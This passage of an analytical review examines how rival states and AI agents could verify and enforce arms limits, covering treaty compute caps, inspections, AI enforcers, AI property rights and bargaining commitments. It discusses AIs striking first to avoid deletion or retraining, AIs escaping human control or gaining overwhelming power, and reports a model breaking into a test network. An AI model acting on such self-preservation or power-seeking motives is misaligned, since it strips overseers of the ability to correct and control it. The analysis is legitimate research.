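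The argument depends on valuing a win at 2, which reflects the paper's view that winning the race would be nearly as dangerous as losing it. A state that thought it could control superintelligence and valued winning at 12 would race whatever its rival did. Daley makes the related point that a state expecting a large and lasting lead has little reason to accept monitoring.

### A detailed scheme: the draft superintelligence agreement

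Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft, published in November 2025, would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition of states. It measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, and sets three levels:

- Anyone may carry out a run of less than 10²² FLOP without asking.
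- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over its code and data for review beforehand and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree, although the accompanying notes say that reporting would be enough.
- Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, and so is further training of an existing model with more than 10²³.

The ban would apply below the frontier of the time. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

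To enforce these limits, the draft would require each state to move its larger computing clusters into declared sites within 120 days. The rule would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would also have to update its register of clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so small owners could not easily break the ban. Larger hidden clusters are more worrying. The table shows the drafters' estimates of how easy clusters are to find, along with computing times scaled from their figure for 16 chips. The scaling assumes that large clusters run as efficiently as small ones.

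| H100 chips in the cluster | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Intelligence services can probably find it | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Fairly difficult | 4 months |

A thousand chips would cost roughly $30 million, which a state could easily afford. But 10²⁴ FLOP is meant to be well below the dangerous level, and the same chips would take more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

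Open breakout would be much faster. A state that expelled inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Destroying the chips and factories could stretch breakout to a decade or more. The drafters chose to keep them so that people could go on using existing AI systems, and are relying on other states to react in time.

At the declared sites, inspectors would watch in person and through cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the records. They could also require slow cables between chips, which would allow models to run but make training them impractical. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Foreign inspectors could have less access to military and intelligence sites. This would make the treaty easier to accept, but inspectors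 would then know least about the sites where a state would most want to cheat.

The weakest part is the search for undeclared sites. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. If intelligence agencies had narrowed the search to 200 equally suspicious buildings, 20 visits would have a 10% chance of finding one secret cluster. Every challenge inspection also needs unanimous approval from the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation of its biological weapons.

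The limits would also become less effective if research continued. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four more years, 16 chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training, and inspectors would interview researchers and offer protection to whistleblowers. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. Tracking people becomes less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because a state can run more copies of an AI researcher without hiring anyone.

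Another of the draft's assumptions is out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running, so controlling training was enough. They warned that later models would require more invasive controls. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has broken into a hardened test network, and AI has sped up work at AI companies. Even a perfectly enforced cap on new training would leave such models in place. For rival AI agents, the cap would slow the growth of some arms but would not remove the ones they already have.

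### What nuclear inspectors have learned, and what remains untested

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reaches a cautiously optimistic conclusion. The strongest verification systems for non-proliferation, arms limits and test bans have had no known major failures. This evidence is limited because few states are known to have attempted serious violations, and undetected violations would be missing from the record.

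Before 1991, international inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that states declared, and they missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran in buildings next to some of them. Experts say the negotiators of the inspection system had assumed that intelligence agencies would report hidden sites and that most states couldn't build a complete nuclear fuel industry of their own. After the discovery, inspectors gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity. An AI treaty that limited inspections to declared data centres would have the same weakness as the earlier nuclear system.

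To prepare for AI, the paper recommends developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. It also recommends starting a limited inspection system soon, with legal powers that states can extend quickly when they have the political will. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when they inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. The advice is sensible, but the nuclear system took decades to improve, and AI agents can gain new abilities in months.

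States already use some of the methods needed to verify such limits, but no arms treaty has yet applied them to AI. Intelligence agencies have monitored treaties from a distance for a century, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place. American export controls restrict where some AI chips can go.

The methods designed for AI are less mature. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that on-chip monitoring able to resist a capable state was two to five years away, and warned that chip owners could probably bypass the security in existing chips. In February 2026, Patell and Guest cited an estimate that flexible hardware guarantees, which would let a chip enforce agreed rules on its own use, might still take several years. The slow cables and the research ban are still mainly proposals. Remote attestation is further along,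 but it can't detect undeclared machines.

### Can one side reassure the other without a treaty?

Patell and Guest consider a scenario in which the United States is pulling ahead in AI and wants to persuade its rivals that it won't use its lead to destroy them. If the rivals believed this, they would have less reason to attack first.

An agent might try to signal honesty by giving up something valuable. In the disarmament game, suppose A publicly destroys something worth 10 to persuade B to disarm. If A is honest, it ends up with 40, no better than if both had stayed armed. If A plans to cheat, it ends up with 72. A has more reason to make the sacrifice if it plans to cheat, so the sacrifice doesn't show that A is honest.

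A deposit that A loses only if it cheats works better because, like the contract payment of 33, it can make cheating worth less than keeping the deal. But a state with overwhelming power might no longer care about the deposit, and its leaders or their aims might have changed by then.

The most convincing reassurance would be to make the harmful act impossible, for example by building AI systems that always refuse to help destroy another country. But a rival would again have to test those systems for hidden behaviour and search for hidden systems. Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply train the model to stop refusing.

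Patell and Guest still think restraint could help, because rivals may doubt that the United States will gain such an advantage or want to use it this way. If so, several imperfect signals might be enough to keep rivals from attacking. But those signals would be a poor reason for a rival to give up its own arms, which requires much more confidence than deciding not to start a war.

### The debate in 2026

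Some arms control specialists focus on more modest agreements. Daley considers a deal where the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body check the records. Both could continue developing AI, but neither would be surprised by the other. He calls this a weaker bargain than a cap and thinks it most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead would last. Other countries that host chips would also have to cooperate.

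Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people working on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a state's civilian programmes stay civilian, while arms control treaties let states check each other's weapons. The draft superintelligence agreement needs both, since it would regulate companies inside each country and limit the two main rivals. Panda and McKeon think politics has been a bigger obstacle than technology in the nuclear case and probably will be for AI. They still want the technical work to start now, and propose an exchange between verification experts.

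The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents a similarly urgent new initiative. Its organisers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape AI together before present choices limit their later options.

Official talks had not reached the question of verifying such limits by late 2026. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI that September, as part of their trade talks, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI, according to Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

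As of 17 November, the next round of talks had not yet taken place, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a channel through which each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Even if it worked well, the channel would carry only what each side chose to report, and neither side could use it to check the other's chips or training runs.

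## Who would enforce a disarmament agreement between AI agents?

Inspections and attestation can reveal that a rival is cheating, but an agent that has already disarmed can do little about it, so somebody else has to punish the cheater. Governments and rebels trying to end civil wars have the same problem, because peace usually requires them to merge their forces into one army.

### Guarantees in civil wars

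Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. About 20% ended in a settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states. The two sides held serious talks in 17 of the civil wars and drafted at least a ceasefire in all but one of those, even though many scholars thought that enemies in a civil war hated each other too much to compromise or were fighting over something they couldn't divide. They were usually more willing to compromise on land reform or elections than on who would protect them once they had disarmed. Disarming in stages only postpones this problem, because each side eventually reaches a point where it can no longer defend itself.

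Walter counted a settlement as successful if it lasted at least five years. An outside guarantee could be anything from a public promise to intervene to an army of 10,000 or more.

| | Settled | Fought until one side won |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Talks without one | 2 | 9 |
| No serious talks | 0 | 24 |

The two settlements without a guarantee were in Colombia and Yemen, where the opposing sides had no organised armies of their own to dismantle. Elsewhere, even generous terms failed without a guarantee. Nigeria's government offered the Ibo rebels an amnesty and mostly Ibo police in their own areas, but the rebels still feared a massacre. In Uganda the two sides agreed in 1985 to share power and form a joint army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the agreement. Zimbabwe's rebels signed in 1979 only after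 Britain agreed to station 1,200 Commonwealth troops there until a new government was in place. Their leader, Robert Mugabe, called the troops at the rebels' assembly points "really vital".

A weak guarantee could be enough if the settlement left each side with some power of its own. In Sudan in 1972, the Ethiopian emperor's personal promise sufficed because the southern rebels also got a regional government and half the posts in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 settlement was vaguer, and it came with 14,000 American troops.

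Walter thinks fighters may refuse a disarmament plan even if it is 95% safe. Refusing could be reasonable if they expect betrayal to destroy them. In the earlier disarmament game, B keeps 8 if A betrays it, and should disarm if the chance of betrayal is below about 24%. If B expected to be destroyed instead, and counted that as a loss of 200, it should disarm only if the chance was below 4%, so it should refuse a plan with a 5% risk.

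One weakness in the evidence for guarantees is that outside powers may offer them mainly where peace is already likely. Walter checked for this by looking only at the 17 wars with talks, and the pattern held, but some talks are more promising than others. Britain and Canada, for example, may have stayed out of Uganda because they expected the deal to fail. Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, noted that nobody had systematically studied how such guarantees come about. Walter also counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, although historians usually date the end of that civil war to 1990. If Lebanon counts as a failure, talks succeeded in five of six cases with a guarantee and two of eleven without, which is still a large difference.

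Critics also question whether a guarantor needs to threaten force, as *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* does for a region where outside forces were small. The 800 armed Venezuelan paratroopers and 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers who backed Nicaragua's 1989 settlement were too few to stop a determined attack. In a later book covering wars up to 1992, Walter still found that fighters rarely made peace without active help from a third party.

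According to Walter, a believable guarantor needs its own reasons to keep the peace, enough force to punish whichever side breaks the agreement, and a way to show that it will act. It doesn't have to be neutral, and white Rhodesians seem to have felt safer because they thought Britain favoured them. Two AI agents in the same country might be able to rely on its government as a guarantor. Agents acting for the United States and China would have no such guarantor, because no outside power is strong enough to punish either country.

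### An enforcer that the rivals build themselves

*Freeing Thucydides*, posted in July 2026, proposes that rival powers could use an AI system to enforce their agreements. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them, but rival powers have never trusted an institution with enough force to do the same. The essay suggests that an AI system could fill this role because it might come with strong guarantees that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely. The rivals would give it control of their weapons so that it could punish cheating, and each side could show it secrets without revealing them to the other.

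The plan works only if AIs can construct the deal and people trust them enough to accept it. A government might forbid its AIs to bargain, but its leaders could then negotiate directly or use other AIs. The essay considers verification a more serious problem because someone could subtly sabotage a jointly trained enforcer. It argues that verification only needs to be good enough to make the deal better than the alternative. It expects very capable AIs to achieve this by inspecting each other's weights, training a successor together, or holding the successor's weights in joint custody.

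The essay doesn't explain how joint custody would work. One possibility is to encrypt the enforcer's weights and split the key between A and B, so that starting or changing the system requires both parts. Either side could then keep the enforcer from restarting after a shutdown by withholding its part. If three agents held parts and any two parts were enough, no single agent could block the enforcer this way, but two could turn it against the third. Under either arrangement, whoever controlled the building could still shut the enforcer down by cutting the power.

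The essay cites the American states, which gave control of military force to a federal government, and the European Union as precedents for rivals creating an enforcer over themselves. Neither precedent is very close. The American states had just fought a war on the same side, and only a later civil war settled whether they could leave. EU members have kept their own armies.

### Arming the enforcer

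The guarantors Walter studied already had armies. A new enforcer would have to get its weapons from the rivals, who would need to trust it first. Handing over the weapons would also shift power, and under Powell's condition a large enough shift can start a war.

Suppose A has 60 weapons and B has 40, and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the weapons used in it. As before, the prize is 100 and a war destroys 20. Both agents hand over the same fraction of their weapons to the enforcer, which may then defend B if A attacks, or may secretly be on A's side.

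| Weapons handed over | Value to A of attacking, if the enforcer defends B | Value to B of fighting, if the enforcer serves A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 32 |
| Half | 24 | 16 |
| Nine-tenths | 4.8 | 3.2 |

Handing over more weapons makes B safer if the enforcer is honest and more vulnerable if it isn't. But the rivals may need to hand over only some of their weapons. If each handed over half, A would get only 24 by attacking, far less than it could get by keeping the peace, and B could still defend itself to some extent if the enforcer betrayed it. This is a good argument for starting with a partial handover, although it would save less money than disarmament because the weapons would still exist. The enforcer would also be as strong as A and B together, which would be dangerous if it had goals of its own.

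Leaders would also have to believe their own AIs. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that this isn't a great obstacle, because armies and economies will become increasingly automated. The AIs that negotiate the deal and explain it to a leader will be ones the leader already relies on for critical work. The leader needs to trust them only enough to prefer the deal to a pre-emptive war or to being hopelessly outgunned within months.

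Years of good service in a job like running supply lines don't show how an AI would behave if it could decide who controls a country's weapons. A leader can notice and correct mistakes in the supply lines, but giving up the weapons may be irreversible. A frightened leader might sign the agreement anyway, without good evidence that the enforcer is reliable.

### Would small agreements grow?

The essay predicts that small agreements would lead to more comprehensive ones, perhaps very quickly, rather than one grand bargain settling everything. It argues that once some agreement is acceptable to everyone, they would all rather give up hard power for good than leave the balance open to future challenges.

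That isn't true of a side that expects to grow stronger. Suppose B's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.6 over the next few years. In a permanent settlement today, B can get at most 52 a year, because A could get 48 by fighting. If B waits, it may get as much as 68. Unless waiting would provoke A to attack, B has good reason to refuse a permanent deal on today's terms. A could offer to compensate B in advance for the strength it expects to gain, but they would have to agree on how strong B was going to be.

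Past arms agreements, such as the naval treaties and New START, have not usually grown in this way. They don't refute the essay, because they had no enforcer, but they show that a successful limited agreement doesn't necessarily lead to a larger one.

A reader of the essay objected that war might come first, because the fear of losing could become intolerable as the stakes rise and things could end "in fire". The reader asked whether AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the risk of one side taking everything. The essay accepts that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but argues that higher stakes also put pressure on rivals to negotiate. It doesn't show which effect would be stronger. The reader's worry seems well founded, because either side can start a war alone, while building a shared enforcer takes time and everyone's consent.

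### Making today's balance of power permanent

*Freeing Thucydides* predicts that competition for power will end even without a deal between the rivals, because one of them might outgrow the rest. With or without a deal, a single system or actor would end up holding all the hard power. Past empires eventually fell or faced outside rivals, but an AI in this position would not die and would have no rivals, so its rule could last indefinitely.

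The terms would depend on who was powerful when the rivals made the deal. If AIs were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could divide the world among themselves and take everyone else's share. The essay acknowledges this danger. It suggests that parties who value a flexible future could leave some matters open, such as cultural change, but that offers little protection to people who have no say in the agreement.

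*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* is more hopeful about such bargains. It argues that the future could be more diverse if major powers agreed to share resources than if one of them won outright. That seems right if the only alternative is a single winner. But it defends voluntary agreements partly on the grounds that they benefit all parties and hurt nobody else, which would not be true if leaders were dividing up what belonged to other people.

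An expiry date would limit the harm from a bad settlement, but it could also lead to war, as a known last round did in Chupilkin's games between language models. The rivals could instead allow only changes that everyone accepts, but then whoever benefited most from the original terms could block any change. Walter's guarantors could eventually leave because the former enemies had formed one government and one army, but AI agents that remained separate might need an enforcer for as long as they existed.

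A permanent agreement also gives each agent more reason to be strong when it signs, because any better terms it gets would last for good. The prospect of such an agreement could therefore set off another arms race.

### Contracts instead of an enforcer

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a more modest way for humans and AIs to make believable promises. They consider AIs of roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. Under present law such an AI is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at will, which gives the AI a reason to strike first. Their model is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier disarmament game. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

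A contract not to attack would not help, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a breach. A legal right not to be deleted would not help either, because it benefits AIs at the expense of humans, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it later. In the model, this right also works only if a one-sided attack is valuable enough. Humans must keep more than 3,000 and AIs must receive more than 1,000, which is possible if a one-sided attack yields 5,000 but not if it yields 3,999.

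Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Humans and AIs could then trade, for example by exchanging computing time for a new vaccine, and each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce. Whoever attacks gives up all future trade, and if each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 gained from an attack.

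That calculation treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones. With a constant discount rate, even endless trade has a limited value, so adding trades can't always make up for discounting, though Salib and Goldstein say it generally would. Endless trade is worth more than 5,000 only if each side values the next trade at more than 99.94% of the present one. If they trade every day, they need to value next year at more than about 80% of this year, which is plausible. If they trade once a month, they need to value it at over 99%.

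Trade also doesn't remove the danger of mutual attack, because a side that expects the other to attack still does better to attack too. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, each should trade even if it thinks an attack is 80% likely. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights would also help, because granting them would signal that humans intended to cooperate.

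Salib and Goldstein's proposal could support limits on arms, though it doesn't require anyone to disarm. An AI that owns nothing and expects to be deleted has nothing to lose by breaking the law, but once it owns property, a court can fine it. The law could then forbid it to buy weapons or improve itself without human oversight, and require it to report how it uses computing power. Salib and Goldstein would set penalties according to how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if it had caused no harm yet. They would not give AIs a right to copy themselves freely or to keep their abilities private.

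When *AI Rights for Human Safety* appeared online, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI might use its wealth to become so powerful that it no longer feared humans or gained from trading with them. They think this could be a long way off, because an AI short of chips might still pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the work better itself. But an AI short of energy might prefer to take the electricity that people need to live.

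They conclude that rights are still more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. This depends on their assumption that humans and moderately powerful AIs would almost certainly fight without rights. If the two sides would probably have coexisted anyway, allowing AIs to accumulate wealth could increase the danger.

Contract law could also help two AI agents deal with each other, as long as both were subject to courts that neither could overpower. Agents of rival states have no such court. They could still trade, and might keep the peace because war would end that trade, but nobody could force the stronger one to pay its debts.

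## Can the power to commit make conflict more likely?

An agent that can bind itself to disarm can also bind itself to a threat. Suppose A tells B to hand over arms worth 20, or A will destroy a data centre worth 50 to B. A would lose 10 by attacking and gain nothing, so it has no reason to attack if B refuses, and B can ignore the threat. But suppose A first hands control to a program that will attack unless B gives in, and B can verify this. B then loses 20 by giving in and 50 by refusing. Readable code and attestation make the threat believable, just as they would a promise.

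The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to back down, because the other side must then concede or go without a deal. He also warned that this could end in stalemate if the bargainer took a fixed position that the other side couldn't accept.

### Two demands for 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes such a stalemate in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both lock in the demand during that delay, the demands total 120% and neither successor can back down.

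Suppose A and B are evenly matched and a war would destroy 40 of a prize worth 100. Each then expects 30 from fighting. A flexible agent will accept 40 from a rival that has committed to demanding 60, and two flexible agents will split the prize equally. The table gives A's result first.

| | B locks in 60 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A locks in 60 | 30, 30 | 60, 40 |
| A stays flexible | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

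A expects to do better by locking in 60 if it thinks B is less than 50% likely to do the same. If each agent puts that chance at 30%, locking in is worth 51 on average and staying flexible is worth 47. Both therefore lock in, and each ends up with 30 only because it underestimated the chance that the other would lock in.

One remedy would be for each agent to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. According to the agenda, this probably would not work, because if B knows that A will back down, B has an incentive to demand 60 and wait. Greater transparency may not help either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that agents who can verify each other's decision procedures may find aggressive commitments more attractive, because rivals will believe those commitments.

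Another remedy is to make a clash less destructive. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally defended the optimistic claim in its title, but in April 2025 its author found a potentially fatal flaw. This left a narrower claim, that a suitable rule could stop a small overlap between demands from ending in disaster. For example, two agents dividing 100 units could each leave the other whatever their own demand didn't cover, minus half a unit, which they would destroy, for every unit by which their own final share fell short of their demand. If both demanded 51, each would end up with 47, but if both demanded 60, each would end up with 20, which is worse than the war.

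### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that agents might rush into such commitments. He considered agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a rival that has already committed, because fighting would leave it worse off. It also knows that similar rivals would give in to it, so each wants to commit first. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, the first to throw out their steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but an agent that stops to think may find that its rival has already committed.

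Even agents that only want fair treatment could end up at war. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullying but define it by different standards of fairness. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, B can use at most 50, and both get nothing if they disagree. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which gives A about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to the second standard and B to the first, each sees the other's demand as bullying and is committed to punishing it.

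One objection is that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself by changing its own code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might have little reputation to protect. He adds that people do threaten and fight each other, especially where there is no government. These are reasons to worry about future agents, not evidence that they will race to make commitments, and Kokotajlo wasn't certain that the problem was big.

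### What agents choose to know

DiGiovanni's June 2026 model, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes more precisely how such failures could happen. It splits a negotiation into two stages, before and after each agent knows which program the other has committed to. In the second stage, the programs exchange demands and disclose what they will do if talks fail. They either agree on a division or lock in incompatible demands and carry out those plans. One simple program demands everything if it can prove that the rival's program would give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree.

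Before that moment, an agent can prepare, for example by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit. It can also commit fully or in part. It might commit in part by handing later decisions to a successor, or by writing a norm of impartial bargaining into a specification that rivals can audit. A partial commitment lets the agent rule out some behaviour early and decide the rest when it knows more.

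An agent can also choose whether to find out what its rival has committed to. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why it might prefer not to, even when a clash would be very damaging. Suppose B could read A's program on a trusted server before choosing its own. A can foresee that a rival who looks first will probably adapt to what it finds, so A's program might demand 65 from any rival that looked. B would then get 35. If B instead commits to demanding 50 without looking, it gets 50 if A's demand is compatible and 30 if they fight. B therefore expects to do better by not looking unless it thinks the chance of a fight is above 75%.

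DiGiovanni finds the same difficulty with a program that starts with a high demand and lowers it if the demands clash, because A could demand more from any program of that kind. An agent might also refuse information to protect itself. If A needs time to develop the program it wants, B may be tempted to make a high demand quickly to influence A. A can remove this temptation by ensuring that it won't see B's demand. But B may do the same, and then neither knows what the other is demanding.

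Two agents that reason in exactly the same way might each expect the other to reach the same fair decision. DiGiovanni doubts that this will generally happen, because agents with the same theory of rational choice may still model the problem differently or notice different evidence.

### Why the model doesn't assume an equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. Two locked-in demands for 60 are not an equilibrium, because either agent would have done better to stay flexible and take 40. In the game's equilibria, either exactly one agent locks in, or both choose at random whether to lock in and fight a quarter of the time. There is no war when exactly one agent locks in, so an analyst who assumed that A and B would reach an equilibrium without randomness would have ruled out war by assumption.

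DiGiovanni disputes the usual defence of the assumption, which is that rational agents learn to predict each other. DiGiovanni argues that these agents have a reason not to learn before committing, and that a rival's past behaviour may be a poor guide because the stakes were lower and the rival's beliefs have since changed. An agent could also predict a rival by asking what it would do in the rival's place, but only if the two are very similar. DiGiovanni instead proposes starting from the beliefs that agents could plausibly hold and working out what agents with those beliefs would do.

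This argument is convincing for two powerful agents negotiating once over who controls the world's weapons, but less so for agents that bargain every day over small amounts, because they can see which demands fail and adjust.

### Keeping the dispute but removing the war

Agents that can't be sure of making compatible demands may still be able to agree in advance on what happens if their demands conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls such an agreement a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every party at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Its main example is a disarmament agreement.

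Two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who either demands the desert or holds back. By default both countries raise armies, with these results:

| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Country 1 holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they fight a war worth −3 to each. Suppose the governments agree not to raise armies, and instruct their representatives to act as if both demanding the desert were still worth −3 to each. The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should decide in the same way. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1.

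The governments don't need to predict what their representatives would do. The agreement raises each country's average result from 0.75 to 1 if each representative would have made the demand a quarter of the time, and from −3 to 1 if both were certain to make it. The governments can sign it without agreeing on what would be fair, because it doesn't determine who gets the desert.

The two countries still need to trust that the other has disarmed. Each country's instruction must apply only if the other gives a matching one, because a country that secretly raised an army could invade its unarmed rival. A safe Pareto improvement therefore relies on verification and binding commitments, like any other arms agreement.

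It also relies on the representatives treating the pretend war as seriously as a real one. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives will play two games with the same structure in the same way, but acknowledge that context can affect how people choose. Language models might play the two games differently because they have learned from human writing, in which war is nothing like a failed diplomatic claim. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) add in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that a rival would need a detailed view of how a representative makes decisions to confirm that it was following such an instruction.

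They prefer promises that outsiders can check by watching what happens, such as a promise not to use certain options, which they also call disarmament. Deciding whether giving up some set of options would be a safe improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game.

The two sides can also settle the dispute through a token game, in which they only announce their moves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. If both sides dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. In the token game, each side privately writes down "dare" or "swerve". They agree beforehand to use payments and chance to turn each payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5. If both write "dare", each gets −2 instead of −9, because they fight only five times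 in twelve and otherwise both swerve. If only one writes "dare", it still gets 5, and the other gets 3 instead of 1. An agent that expected its rival to back down therefore loses nothing by agreeing. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements much more common.

### Giving threats a harmless target

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposes applying the same idea to threats. An agent adopts an additional goal that its principal doesn't care about, in the hope that rivals will threaten that goal instead of the ones its principal does care about. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) study how to give such goals to agents built on language models. In their example, the surrogate goal is to prevent money from being burned.

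Suppose A again demands arms worth 20, and B's agent gives in 70% of the time, perhaps because it has bound itself to resist some threats and A can't tell which. A's program attacks the data centre whenever the agent refuses. B then makes its agent care as much about an empty warehouse, worth 1 to B, as about the data centre. The agent gives in just as often when A threatens the warehouse instead, and A loses 9 by destroying it, compared with 10 for the data centre.

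| | A threatens the data centre | A threatens the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| B's average loss | 29 | 14.3 |
| A's average gain | 11 | 11.3 |

A prefers to threaten the warehouse, and B's average loss falls by half. A surrogate goal reduces the damage when extortion fails, but it doesn't protect against extortion, since B still hands over its arms as often as before.

The margin is thin, because A would gain more by threatening the data centre if B's agent gave in over the warehouse 68% of the time instead of 70%. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. B could allow for this by having its agent give in over the warehouse 75% of the time. A would then gain 12.75, which leaves room for error, but B's average loss would rise to 15.25. Baumann describes this as a trade-off between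 deflecting threats and keeping a strong bargaining position. DiGiovanni's model assumes no private information, and the research agenda expects safe improvements to be unusually robust, but whether surrogate goals work at all could depend on hidden information.

The surrogate goal also has to be believable without interfering with the agent's other goals. A rival that suspects B's agent doesn't mind losing the warehouse will go back to threatening the data centre. If the agent minds too much, it may waste resources guarding the empty warehouse.

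### When would agents accept these arrangements?

Agents may not choose an agreement even if it would benefit all of them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that choose their programs separately, based on their own beliefs about each other, which may be mistaken. The paper proposes a renegotiation program, which first works out what would happen if both agents used their original programs. If that outcome would be wasteful, the program proposes one that is better for both agents, and accepts it if the other program proposes the same one. Otherwise it behaves exactly as the original program would have.

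In the research agenda's example, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands at least 50% and the other 80%, and when talks fail, one of them sets off a doomsday device. When they can renegotiate, they make the same demands and still fight for control, but neither sets off the device.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent expects to lose nothing by being willing to renegotiate if it is certain that rivals won't treat it worse for this. This is consistent with the earlier argument that A would demand more from a program that backs down, because A can't exploit a renegotiation program in the same way. If A raises its demand because B is willing to renegotiate, A disqualifies itself from renegotiation, and B's program returns to its original behaviour.

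The agents also have to propose the same improvement, which could start the bargaining again. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If each agent also believes that its rival won't exploit certain additions to its set, each can expect at least what it would get from its worst efficient outcome, meaning one that wastes nothing. In the 60% game that is 40, compared with 30 from war. But if the efficient outcomes include one side taking everything, the guarantee falls to zero, so it helps least when the possible settlements are most lopsided.

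Making conflict less destructive can also encourage agents to risk it. Suppose A and B agree that if their demands clash, they will fight with less destructive weapons, so that each gets 40 instead of 30. An agent that locks in a demand for 60 now gets 60 if its rival stays flexible and 40 if its rival also locks in. A flexible agent gets 50 or 40 in the same two cases. Locking in is never worse, so both have more reason to do it. B can foresee this and refuse the agreement. The research agenda therefore predicts that agents will take part only if the arrangement doesn't lead their rivals to demand more. It is still unclear whether this only means that an agent's demands mustn't depend on whether its rival takes part, or also that they mustn't depend on whether it expects the rival to.

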